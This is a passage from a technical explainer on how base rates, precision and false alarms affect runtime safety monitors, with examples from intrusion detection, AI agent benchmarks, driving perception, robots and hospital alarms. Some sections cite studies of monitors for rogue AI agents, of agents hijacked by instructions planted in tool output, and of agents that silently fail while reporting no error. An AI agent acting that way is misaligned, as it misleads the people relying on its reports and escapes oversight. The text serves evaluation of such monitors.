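$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \cdot \frac{1 - p}{p}$$

For half the alarms to be real, the last factor is 1, so the FPR has to be about 0.08%, or one false alarm in 1,250 safe decisions. For 90% of them to be real, the FPR has to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

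Because the TPR is at most 1, most of a monitor's alarms can be real only if its FPR is below $\pi/(1-\pi)$, which is almost the same as the base rate when failures are rare. If one case in a thousand is a failure and the monitor flags 1% of safe cases, most of its alarms are false even if it catches every failure.

An alarm that is probably false can still be informative. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of failure from 0.1% to 3.8%. A reviewer who checked all 2,078 alarms would find 80 failures, compared with about two in 2,078 randomly chosen decisions.

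*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for rogue AI agents, includes a pattern-matching monitor called StaticGuard that caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the others, a TPR/FPR ratio of 1.1. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test set and 8.9% of the runs StaticGuard flagged, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a run was rogue. A monitor that used a language model as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs with an FPR of 5.6%, a ratio of 17, and 60% of its alarms were real.

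### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that scans computer logs for intruders. The argument starts from a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed that:

- the computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day;
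- there are one or two attempted intrusions a day;
- each intrusion affects about ten records;
- one security officer, who probably has other duties too, responds to the alarms.

With two intrusions a day, 20 of the million records come from intruders, so the base rate is 0.002%.

| TPR | FPR | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
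| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 before most of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognize intrusions, is what limits an intrusion detector. He doubted that detectors of the time could reach such a low rate while catching at least half of intrusions.

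The table counts single records. Axelsson also grouped every ten records into one event. This leaves the base rate and the precision unchanged but divides the number of alarms by ten. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the officer would then get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson thought nobody would bother to respond to alarms with that many false ones among them.

These numbers are guesses. Axelsson called them subjective and asked for measurements, but they don't have to be very accurate for the conclusion to hold. With ten times as many intrusions, the required FPR would still be very strict, at about 1 in 10,000. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more ordinary records while intrusions probably don't increase at the same rate. The same would happen to a chatbot monitor if traffic grew tenfold while the number of dangerous conversations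 stayed the same.

### Silence is almost always right

Axelsson calculated the reverse quantity too, which is the probability that a case is safe when the monitor raises no alarm:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{(1 - \pi)(1 - \text{FPR})}{(1 - \pi)(1 - \text{FPR}) + \pi(1 - \text{TPR})}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is tiny whatever the TPR, so the result is always close to 1. Here is the monitor with a 2% FPR again, with three different TPRs.

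| TPR | Failures missed | Correct silences | Share of silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 97,902 | 99.98% |
| 40% | 60 | 97,902 | 99.94% |
| 0% | 100 | 97,902 | 99.90% |

The last monitor never catches a failure, but when it raises no alarm, it is still correct 99.9% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Accuracy has the same weakness, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also points out for monitors of AI agents. The miss rate avoids this weakness and would be 100% for this monitor.

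### Test sets full of failures

Evaluators usually put far more failures into a test set than a system would produce in use, because they need failures to measure the TPR. The precision on that test set is then a poor estimate of the precision in use.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) provides an extreme case. It studies silent failures, in which an AI agent leaves a task undone but reports no error and replies fluently. The agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and a run counted as a success only if it left the company's database in the right state. The detector combined three signals: how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs, how far its text was from the text in those runs, and whether any tool had returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold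 so that the detector would flag about 10% of successful runs.

Of the 165 runs, 144 failed, a rate of 87%. The detector caught 63.2% of the failures with a precision of 0.978. That precision is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm on every run would have had a precision of 0.873. Naagarajan and Streif then recalculated precision at lower failure rates, keeping the same TPR and FPR, and repeated the calculation for a stricter threshold.

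| FPR | TPR | Precision on the test set | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 0.978 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 57.6% | 0.988 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. Even the lower figures are uncertain, because the test set had only 21 successful runs. The published precision fits 91 real alarms and two false ones. A third false alarm would have raised the FPR to 14% and lowered the precision at a 5% failure rate from 0.25 to 0.19.

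In the same study, Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to score each run in a larger set from 0 to 100 for failure. Of the 660 runs, 64 were successful. The model gave 640 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successes. If a score of 100 counts as an alarm, the precision is 90% and the recall is 97%, but the FPR is 100%. If only 5% of runs failed, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 4.8%, slightly worse than picking runs at random.

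Test sets in this field often have inflated failure rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. An agent is hijacked when instructions planted in a tool's output redirect it to an attacker's goal. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

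Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on 831 attacked and 825 safe sessions from a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift. One was a simple statistical model whose inputs were the tools an agent had called and features such as the number of calls. Its AUROC was 0.879, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With its threshold fixed on training data, it caught 77.1% of the attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the safe ones.

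On the test set, where half the sessions are attacks, those rates give a precision of about 80%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, precision falls to 7.6%. An analyst would then get 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 would be real. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only one alarm in 250 would be real.

A second detector, which also used the order of the tool calls, caught fewer attacks (68.2%) but flagged only 4.5% of safe sessions. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was 23.8%, about three times that of the first detector.

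### Restating precision for an assumed base rate

To estimate precision in use, the evaluator measures the TPR on the test set's failures and the FPR on its safe cases, then puts both into the precision formula with the base rate expected in use. The proportion of failures in the test set does not need to match that base rate.

Some evaluators instead discard failures until the test set has a realistic base rate. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, argue that this is unnecessary and can cause large errors, since it leaves fewer failures from which to measure the TPR. They recommend building the test set to measure the TPR and FPR as precisely as possible, then accounting for the base rate in the formula. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks to reach a 2% share, and the uncertainty range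 for one score was about two and a half times as wide as in the later version.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, reports precision this way. A language model reads the early steps of an agent's work, each of which looks harmless, and predicts whether the work will end in an unethical act. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical sequences but reports precision at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of only 44%.

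The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical sequences and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed 13.9% of the sequences, but its precision was 34.9%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100.0% but missed 30.8%.

The 8% estimates the share of user queries to chatbots that are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that this is not the rate at which models misbehave, but calls it the closest proxy. The true rate could easily be ten times lower, and a model could then fail the 70% test without any change in its behavior.

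GPT-5.4's precision of 1.000 means that it raised no false alarms in the test, but no finite test can show that its FPR is exactly zero. An FPR of zero would give a precision of 1 at every base rate, whereas if the true FPR were 0.5%, precision would be 92% at a base rate of 8% and only 12% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Often no single base rate is correct. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in some places than in others. A car's perception system likewise fails more often in some cities and seasons. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting precision over a range of base rates, with the base rate on a logarithmic scale. A small table of precision at several base rates also works.

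| Base rate | Monitor from the running example (TPR 80%, FPR 2%) | *StepShield*'s language-model judge (TPR 95.4%, FPR 5.6%) | Silent-failure detector (TPR 63.2%, FPR 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 65% | 41% |
| 1% | 29% | 15% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.63% |
| 0.01% | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

In the lower rows, precision is roughly the base rate multiplied by TPR/FPR. If the estimated base rate is ten times too high, the calculated precision will be nearly ten times too high. Few people know the failure rate of a new system to within a factor of ten, so a single restated precision figure is much less certain than it looks.

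The three monitors rank in the same order in every row because, at a given base rate, precision depends only on TPR/FPR. Scores that combine precision with recall, such as F1, can rank monitors differently at different base rates. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check whether a paper's citations are real. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the fake citations and flagged 15.4% of the real ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fakes and flagged 5.0% of the real ones. On the test set, where 54% of citations were fake, Claude had the higher F1 score, 0.89 against 0.63. At a base rate of 2%, the same detection rates would give Claude an F1 of 0.19 and Gemini 0.24. Brabec and colleagues warn that a researcher could exploit such reversals by picking a base rate at which a favored method wins.

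### When the restated figure is wrong

Restating precision for a different base rate assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that this assumption is often unreasonable. They wrote that it fails when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, and when the features a classifier uses are causes of the class.

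Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought this was overstated and gave examples where the assumption holds. In one, a factory coats fluorescent tubes with a heated vapor. As the heating element ages, it more often fails to heat properly, so more tubes are poorly coated. Good and defective tubes each look the same as before, so an inspection test keeps its TPR and FPR while the base rate rises, and the formula works.

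They accepted that uneven changes among subclasses are a problem, and gave the example of mobile-phone fraud. Legitimate users include business customers and teenagers, who use their phones differently. If a promotion brings in many teenagers, a fraud detector's false positive rate can change even though no customer has changed behavior.

The harder situation is often the one that applies to runtime monitors, because the conditions that cause failures also make safe cases look unusual. Suppose the 100,000 decisions in the running example come from a car's camera system, and it rains 10% of the time.

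| | Dry | Rain | Overall, 10% rain | Overall, 50% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Precision | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

In a wet season, when it rains half the time, the base rate triples. An engineer who recalculated precision with the new base rate but the old FPR of 2% would predict 10.7%. The actual precision is 3.9%, because the extra rain raises the FPR as well as the base rate.

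Abbasi and colleagues measured how much the mix of safe cases affects the FPR. Their safe sessions included ordinary ones and "hard negatives", which resemble attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. The overall FPR is the average of these two rates, weighted by each group's share of the safe sessions. Hard negatives made up 27% of the safe sessions in the test set, which gives the 19.2% reported above.

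| Attack rate | Precision, ordinary sessions only | Precision, 27% hard negatives | Precision, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 42% | 31% | 18% |

At every attack rate below 10%, changing the safe sessions from all ordinary to all hard cuts precision to about a third of its original value, or slightly more. Halving the attack rate reduces precision less. Nobody knows what share of real sessions resemble attacks, so both the attack rate and the mix of ordinary and hard safe sessions need a range. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating this mix with every precision figure.

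Their results for AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor, show how much the FPR can vary between test sets. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of safe sessions from AgentDojo, another benchmark, and 31.3% of those from AgentDrift. It caught nearly the same share of attacks on both, 88.3% and 87.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would therefore be 32% with the AgentDojo rates and 5.4% with the AgentDrift rates. To learn which figure applies to its own agents, an organization would have to run the monitor on its own safe sessions.

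Doctors have known this problem for decades as the "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopedic clinic, and finds a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. A second study tests people from the general population, where many cases are borderline, and finds a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 8%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% infection rate would calculate a precision of 78% from the first study and 50% from the second.

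Like the first study, a monitor test set that contains only obvious crashes and flawless runs leaves out the borderline cases, so the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the restated precision all look too good.

Restated precision can also be too low. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous measurement, such as blood sugar, and lowered the average measurement in the population. The disease became rarer, and both the TPR and the FPR of the test fell. The FPR fell proportionally more, so restating precision with the TPR and FPR from the high-risk population would have given too low a figure.

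An evaluator who knows which conditions matter can correct for much of the effect of a changing mix by measuring the FPR separately in each condition. The overall FPR for a new mix is then a weighted average of those rates. When the mix of failure causes changes, the TPR can be recalculated in the same way from separate rates for each cause. Once the system is in use, operators can also check a random sample of alarms and count how many are real. This measures precision directly, without assuming a base rate, but it cannot reveal failures the monitor missed.

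## What missed failures and false alarms each do to safety

A precision of 4% means 24 false alarms for every real one. If an alarm only makes a chatbot check its answer again, catching one dangerous answer is worth 24 unnecessary checks. If it makes a car brake hard on a motorway, the 24 unnecessary stops may injure more people than the one failure would have. Whether a monitor makes a system safer therefore depends on the effects of the fallback after both real and false alarms.

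### The break-even precision

Let $H$ be the harm of a failure, $h$ the harm of a needless fallback, and $e$ the chance that the fallback prevents the failure. Suppose a monitor with precision $p$ raises an alarm. With probability $p$ the failure is real, and acting on the alarm prevents an average harm of $eH$. With probability $1-p$ the case is safe, and acting causes harm $h$. Acting pays when

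$$p \cdot eH > (1-p) \cdot h$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{h}{h + eH}$$

If the fallback always works and a needless fallback is half as harmful as a failure, the monitor's precision has to exceed 33% for it to reduce overall harm. If a needless fallback is a thousandth as harmful as a failure, a precision of 0.1% is enough. If the fallback then works only half the time, the required precision roughly doubles, to 0.2%.

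The rule requires $h$ and $H$ to be in the same unit, so somebody has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one collision. The rule applies to a monitor's alarms as a group. Choosing a threshold is a separate problem, because lowering the threshold adds alarms that are less likely to be correct than the existing ones.

### A cautious monitor and a sensitive one

This example again has 100,000 decisions with 100 failures, and the fallback always works. A needless fallback does 0.5% of the harm of a failure, so 200 of them do as much harm as one failure. The table compares two monitors, with harm expressed as the equivalent number of failures.

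| | Cautious monitor | Sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 30% | 95% |
| FPR | 0.01% | 20% |
| Failures prevented | 30 | 95 |
| Failures remaining | 70 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 19,980 |
| Harm from false alarms | 0.05 | 99.9 |
| Total harm | 70.05 | 104.9 |
| Precision | 75% | 0.47% |

With no monitor, the total harm is 100. The cautious monitor misses most failures but removes 30% of the harm, and its false alarms add almost none. The sensitive monitor prevents nearly every failure but leaves total harm slightly higher than with no monitor, because its precision of 0.47% is just below the break-even value of 0.50%.

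The average harm per decision shows why the two kinds of error are so different:

$$\text{harm} = \pi \,(1 - e \cdot \text{TPR})\, H + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR} \cdot h$$

The first term is the harm from failures. It can't exceed $\pi H$, the original risk, so a low TPR alone can at worst leave that risk unchanged. The second term is new harm the monitor adds, and it isn't limited by the original risk. A monitor that raised an alarm on every decision would prevent all 100 failures here but add as much harm as about 500 failures.

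But the result depends heavily on $h$. Suppose the system is a drug pump, the failure is a fatal overdose, and the fallback delays the next dose by a second while the pump takes another reading. A needless delay then does almost no harm, and the sensitive monitor is much better.

| Harm of a needless fallback, as a share of $H$ | Total harm, cautious monitor | Total harm, sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
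| 0.5% | 70.05 | 104.9 |
| 0.4% | 70.04 | 84.9 |
| 0.1% | 70.01 | 25.0 |
| 0.001% | 70.00 | 5.2 |

The two monitors are equally good when $h$ is about 0.33% of $H$. An engineer who misjudged $h$ by a factor of five could easily pick the wrong one.

### When a low TPR is itself dangerous

The 70 failures that the cautious monitor misses would have happened without it too, so adding it can't make the system more dangerous as long as nothing else changes. But people may act differently because the monitor is there, and it can still be far from good enough.

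Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions and is allowed at most 10 failures. If the monitor is the only barrier between an error and an accident, a TPR of 30% leaves 70 failures, seven times the limit. The monitor is worth having, but it does not make the system safe enough to run. A second, independent barrier that stopped 90% of the remaining failures would reduce the 70 to seven. Whether a given TPR is adequate therefore depends on the rest of the system.

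People may also treat a monitor's silence as proof of safety. Researchers who study how people use automation call this reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as accepting the absence of an alarm as a true reflection of the state of the world. Suppose a human operator notices half of all failures unaided. If the operator keeps watching just as closely after the cautious monitor is added, the two together catch 65 of 100 failures, because the monitor catches 30 and the operator catches half of the other 70. If the operator stops watching whenever the monitor is silent, the two catch only 30, which is 20 fewer than the operator would catch alone.

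Experience does little to correct this habit when failures are rare. Only about one in 1,400 of the times the cautious monitor raises no alarm is there a failure, so an operator could work for a long time before seeing it miss one.

Studies of medical screening provide some evidence of over-reliance. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched images for rare cancers while software marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place, and the paper concludes that they relied too much on the marks. The miss rate was 21% with one way of presenting the marks and 32% with another, with no difference in false alarms, although these results came from separate experiments.

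### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin and colleagues proposed three metrics that measure what a monitor does to the whole system. They compare the system with its monitor, the system without it, and an imaginary system whose model is always right. Let $f$ be the model, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ the perfect model. A safety return $R^S(x)$ scores how safely events unfold after input $x$, and a mission return $R^M(x)$ scores how well the system does its job. Over a test set of $n$ inputs, the metrics are

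$$\text{Safety Gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f,m}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\right)$$

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so their sum is the same for every monitor.

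In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 when the model is wrong and the monitor is silent, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 when the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Only real alarms then add to Safety Gain, only misses add to Residual Hazard, and only false alarms add to Availability Cost:

$$\text{SG} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR}, \qquad \text{RH} = \pi \cdot (1 - \text{TPR}), \qquad \text{AC} = (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

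Precision is Safety Gain divided by the sum of Safety Gain and Availability Cost.

Readers can also use these equations to convert published values back into rates. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered lighting. One used features from an autoencoder, and the other used features from the classifier.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | TPR | FPR |
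|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The second monitor's Availability Cost is only half as high, but its alarms contain no information about which answers are wrong. It flags 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct answers, so it does no better than raising alarms at random on 23% of images.

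*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the metrics to rare hazards in real driving photographs. It counted an error as hazardous only if the detector missed a stopped car ahead, which happened in roughly 0.5% of the images.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
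| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The neural network removed about 85% of the hazard but flagged 77% of the safe images. Its precision was 0.6%, so acting on its alarms would reduce overall harm only if a needless fallback did less than 0.6% as much harm as a missed car. Drivers probably wouldn't tolerate a handover request on three out of four images.

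The fuzzy-rule monitor designed by Salvi and colleagues raised few false alarms but caught no hazards. They attribute this to having limited the test to conditions in which the detector was already reliable, leaving little to gain. The neural network did catch some hazards, however. The numbers are also small. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should have the same sum for every monitor, but the sums for the five monitors tested range from 0.0038 to 0.0057, a difference of only a few images.

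### Scoring accidents instead of errors

The simple version treats every error as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car is in more danger if it reads a "stop" sign as "speed limit 30" than if it reads "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20". Their metrics allow an evaluator to score errors by their consequences instead, which can give very different results.

In one of their experiments, Guerin and colleagues simulated a car driving along a city street where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in its path. The monitor raises an alarm if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible, and an alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames with faults such as smoke, sun flare and sensor noise.

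| What counts as a failure | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of about 9% on detection errors, but it prevented only half of the accidents, and availability fell by 80%. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs without the monitor, or about eight runs, so it prevented around four.

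The fallback explains most of the lost availability. If frames were independent, an FPR of 9% would produce a false alarm after about 12 frames on average, and the car would then stand still for the remaining 200 or so. A real car could set off again, so 80% is probably too pessimistic. On the other hand, the simulated car stopped instantly, and the safety score included only collisions with the pedestrian, so it would not have changed if another driver had hit the car from behind after a needless stop.

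A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that loses track of its position over a city and has to land at once. A model labels the ground below and proposes landing zones that avoid roads and buildings. The monitor inspects each zone more closely and rejects any that seems to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

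The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on its decisions about single zones, but only about a third when judged on where the drone finally came down (a Safety Gain of 0.108, with 0.212 remaining). Rejecting a good zone can be dangerous because there may be no other. In some cases the monitor's Safety Gain was negative, meaning the drone would have landed more safely without it. For this drone, $h$ is a possible crash onto a road, the same kind of harm the monitor is there to prevent.

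### An alarm helps only if the fallback works

So far we have treated $e$ as a fixed number. Several 2026 studies of AI agents measured how often an intervention rescues a failing run and how often it spoils a good one.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. They then compared the same tasks with and without the monitor. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the monitor, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. The change in the success rate is

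$$\Delta = \pi r - (1-\pi) d$$

so the monitor helps only if the base rate of failure exceeds $d/(r+d)$. This is the break-even rule for a whole system. The recovery rate combines the TPR with $e$, and the disruption rate combines the FPR with the chance that a needless intervention ruins the task.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded on 64% of tasks alone and on at most 38.5% with the monitor. Another model, GLM-4.7, scored 70.3% alone and no better with the monitor. The monitor helped in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores where agents usually fail. In a 50-task pilot with the model Qwen-3-8B, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so intervening would raise the success rate only if more than 82% of tasks failed, and about 89% did. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically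 significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

The condition is strict when failures are rare. If 1% of tasks fail, the recovery rate must be more than 99 times the disruption rate. Even a monitor that rescued every failing task would do net harm if it disrupted more than about 1% of the tasks that would otherwise succeed.

Models differ widely in how well they handle a false alarm. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) calculated the break-even precision for four small open models on mathematics problems. Theron cut off each flawed solution after its first wrong step, inserted a note giving either 10% confidence in the work so far or, for comparison, 95%, and let the model continue. Theron then did the same with solutions that had no errors. The break-even precision is the loss on error-free solutions divided by the sum of that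 loss and the gain on flawed ones, as in $h/(h+eH)$. The table shows the results when Theron also instructed the model to recheck its work if its confidence fell below 50%.

| Model | Gain after an error (points) | Loss on sound work (points) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

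If one step in a hundred is wrong, a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% has a precision of 29%, which would be just enough for Qwen but far too low for Llama or Mistral. If one step in a thousand is wrong, its precision is 3.8%, and its alarms would make all four models worse. The figure for Phi-4 is the least certain, because it is based on only 18 sound solutions and the loss was not statistically significant.

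The models' own stated confidence gave little warning of their errors. At the first wrong step, it still averaged between 95% and 100%. It fell by ten points or more on 8.7% of Llama's errors and on at most 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Even for a single agent, $e$ varies from case to case. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted ALFWorld runs from the same point and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, where the expert could no longer rescue the task. The risk score did not separate the two groups. Correcting the probabilities doesn't help, since it changes the scores but not their order.

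Training the monitor to predict the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure did help. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained this way succeeded in 45% of episodes and handed over in 35%, while one that acted on failure risk succeeded in 37% and handed over in 48%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, so the benefit depends on how often the expert can change the outcome.

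An intervention can also look better than it is because it gives the agent another attempt. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run? (2026)*, a study of coding agents, therefore recommends comparing interventions at equal numbers of attempts. If retrying after an alarm fixes 20% of failures and retrying at random fixes just as many, the alarm provided no benefit.

### Whether robot alarms come in time

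For a robot, $e$ also depends on when the alarm comes, because a dropped block may roll out of reach. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long failing episodes stay recoverable. They ran two robot controllers in simulation, saved the complete state every 8 or 10 steps, and restarted from the saved states 128,340 times. From each state, the robot either carried on or first performed a scripted recovery, in which it paused, let go of anything it held and pulled back its arm. They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%.

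In the main test of one controller, OpenVLA-OFT, 66 episodes failed. Only 14 of them had a saved state from which the robot could recover by carrying on. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised that number to 34. In the other 32, neither response worked from any saved state, so even a perfect monitor could not have rescued them with these two options.

The chance to recover also passed early. With both options available, the median last recoverable state came at step 64 of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the robot's arm has stopped moving for too long, caught 88% of the failures, but at step 133 on average. This is weaker evidence of bad timing than it seems, because alarms raised at random moments also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

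Recovery did not always help. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues added noise to weaken the controller, the scripted recovery reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 of 51 in one setting and from 51 to 41 of 87 in another.

They also calculated whether it would pay to stop the robot at each alarm and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of the time for a typical successful episode at 0.1. Their break-even false alarm rate follows from the same comparison as before:

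$$\text{FPR}^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \frac{\text{saving from stopping a failure early}}{\text{cost of a needless reset}}$$

For the arm-movement monitor, stopping a failing episode saved only 0.09, because a failed episode ends in a reset anyway and the alarm just brings it forward. A needless reset wasted 1.24, including the extra attempt. With 13.7% of episodes failing, the break-even FPR was 1.0%, but the actual FPR was 7.3%. About 66% of the alarms were real, which is very good precision when failures are rare. But at these values, precision would have to exceed 93% for resets to save more than they waste.

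Even an ideal detector that caught every failure at the first step would need to keep its FPR to 2.0% to 3.3% or lower on the two main tests. Across 15 comparisons, none of the real monitors reliably had a lower cost than never intervening. By the usual measures of detection and timing, the same monitors had passed in 61 of 75 verdicts. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new episodes.

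Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor was clearly worthwhile on the main tests. One monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations with the weakened controller, where failures were more common.

These results are about wasted time, since every failure in the study was a robot running out of time in a simulator, with no damage or injuries. If each failure also caused damage that an alarm could prevent, even a small amount could change the conclusion. At the published rates, damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset per failure would make the arm-movement monitor's alarms worth acting on.

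### How people respond to frequent false alarms

When the fallback is a person, false alarms can weaken that person's response to real ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that they miss as few critical events as possible. As a result, most of the alarms are false. Operators may then lose trust in them and respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect.

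Experiments support this only in part. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes, aided by warning sounds. In the first experiment, the system missed some hazards but gave no false alarms. The second experiment added false alarms, and participants then ignored the warnings, even in the condition where they were more reliable. But the paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers responded about equally often at different false alarm rates. One found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a critical event.

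Bonafide et al. (2015, *Monitor Alarms and Response Time*) examined bedside monitor alarms in a children's hospital. On the ordinary ward, 38.9% of 1,431 alarms were valid, but only 1.0% called for action. In intensive care, 75.6% of 1,014 alarms were valid and 12.9% called for action. A ward nurse who answered every alarm would therefore answer about 99 that needed no action for each one that did, although many of the 99 were correct readings. In a later study led by Bonafide, nurses took over 10 minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of alarms called for action, according to a US government summary (PSNet, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, 2017).

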